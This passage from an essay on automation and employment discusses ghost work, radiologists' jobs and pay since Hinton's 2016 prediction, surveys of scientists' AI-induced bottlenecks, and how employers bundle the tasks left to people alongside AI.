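People might stay employed even if no particular task remains theirs. In their 2019 book *Ghost Work*, the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri argue that attempts to automate human work keep creating new tasks for people. In one of their examples, an Uber driver shaves off his beard, and his selfie no longer matches the photograph on file. The software sends both pictures to a worker in India, who decides whether they show the same man. The driver has to wait for the answer. This job did not exist before Uber automated its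 identity checks. By Gray and Suri's argument, once software can match such photographs, companies will try to automate something harder, and that will need people too.

There is some historical support for this argument. Weavers kept working in large numbers after the power loom arrived, but spent more of their time fixing problems and looking after several looms at once. More recently, the people who train AI models have gone from labelling pictures to writing standards for legal memos.

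The claim is difficult to refute if any new task counts, since there will always be some task that people do for machines. A stronger, testable version is that the total hours people spend helping automated systems will not fall as automation spreads. This version would be wrong if the use of AI grew for several years while those hours fell across the economy, including the hours of contractors abroad. A fall in one industry would not be enough, because Gray and Suri expect the work to move to other industries. Nobody publishes such a total, and companies that withhold their intervention rates make it harder to estimate.

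Even if the stronger version is true, it may be little comfort to the people doing today's last task, because a new task in another city that requires other skills does not replace the one they lose. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, study the American telephone company AT&T, which took nearly a century to replace its switchboard operators with machines. That was long enough for many operators to spend their whole careers at the switchboard, but the job still disappeared.

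### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was largely right about what AI could do with many kinds of image, but wrong about the jobs. Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists is still growing and is projected to rise by 26 per cent or more over the next three decades, a slow rate of about 0.8 per cent a year.

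Pay has risen too. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a September 2025 article by Deena Mousa, puts the average income of American radiologists that year at $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Prices rose by about 36 per cent over the decade, so the real gain was roughly 9 per cent. Estimates of doctors' pay vary, and this one is well above the $360,000 in the calculation Doctorow quotes, but a collapse in demand should have shown up in either figure.

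The law firm Reed Smith summarises Mousa's explanations. Most AI tools cover a few common conditions, such as strokes and breast cancer, and there is too little good data to build tools for some others. Hospitals order more scans as the population ages, and training programmes produce too few radiologists to keep up. Regulators and insurers are reluctant to let software make a diagnosis by itself.

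Mousa also cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time reading images, so an AI that did all the reading instantly would let each radiologist handle at most 56 per cent more patients. A growing number of scans could absorb much of that extra capacity.

West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, replies that the law protects radiologists in ways that few other workers can expect. He sampled ten AI radiology products and found none that patients could legally use by themselves. Only one had its own billing code, which a hospital could use only if a person had also done some of the work. He adds that malpractice insurance does not cover a diagnosis by AI alone. A commenter objected that hospitals, not patients, would replace radiologists, and that the law may be strict partly because the tools are not yet good enough.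 West answered that only trained specialists were permitted to use the first product in his sample, so a hospital could not give it to just anyone.

West is right that radiology cannot show what employers do when they are free to do without people. Translation is better evidence of that, and its workers have fared much worse. But radiology does show that law, insurance and a varied job can together preserve a division of labour for at least ten years after a famous prediction of its end. Places where the rules have loosened will provide further evidence. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for a system that reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. If hospitals that use such systems keep hiring radiologists, the law cannot be the only reason the division of labour has lasted.

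### What scientists say is holding them up

Scientists are a useful comparison because they face fewer legal barriers to using AI. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 44 per cent said that over the previous two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages easier, the bottleneck moves to testing and checking.

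Checking uses up part of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46 per cent of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. The figure comes from a survey of people recruited through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI, and it relies on their own estimates.

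A randomised trial suggests the same. In *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic reports giving 400 social scientists free access to its coding agent for two months. After six months they had started 14 per cent more empirical projects than a control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. A later stage of the work may have held them up, or six months may have been too short to finish the extra papers.

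None of this shows that the new bottleneck will stay where it is. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratory automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. The human share could also become very small without disappearing. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) models how far AI might speed up research. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), output in statistics and computer science would roughly double with AI's present abilities, and would rise at most 15- or 16-fold if AI did everything except the physical steps. These are scenarios rather than forecasts. By the simple arithmetic used earlier, a 16-fold limit means about 6 per cent of the original work remains.

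### Lasting work without serving a machine

A person can have a permanent role in the work without being a reverse centaur. In the ten-hour job, the division of labour is the same whether the employer gives the checker enough time to judge properly or sets a pace that makes this impossible.

Employers also decide how to combine the tasks that remain. Gans describes two ways a hospital could reorganise radiology once AI reads the images. It could give radiologists a broad job, advising other doctors and overseeing the AI, or it could split the work between a senior clinician who advises and a specialist who monitors the AI. The broad job keeps the radiologist in charge of a patient's case. The specialist could spend all day waiting for rare mistakes, although a specialist with the authority to change or withdraw the system would be much better off.

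The better jobs may be scarce. Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that a company can eliminate the junior job whose task was automated and preserve its most expert job by adding oversight of the AI to it. The expert who remains may well be a centaur.

People who do physical work can also be either centaurs or reverse centaurs. A plumber who asks an AI why a boiler keeps losing pressure, then inspects the boiler and decides what to do, is a centaur, unlike the warehouse picker. Both may keep their jobs for a long time because robots are clumsy.
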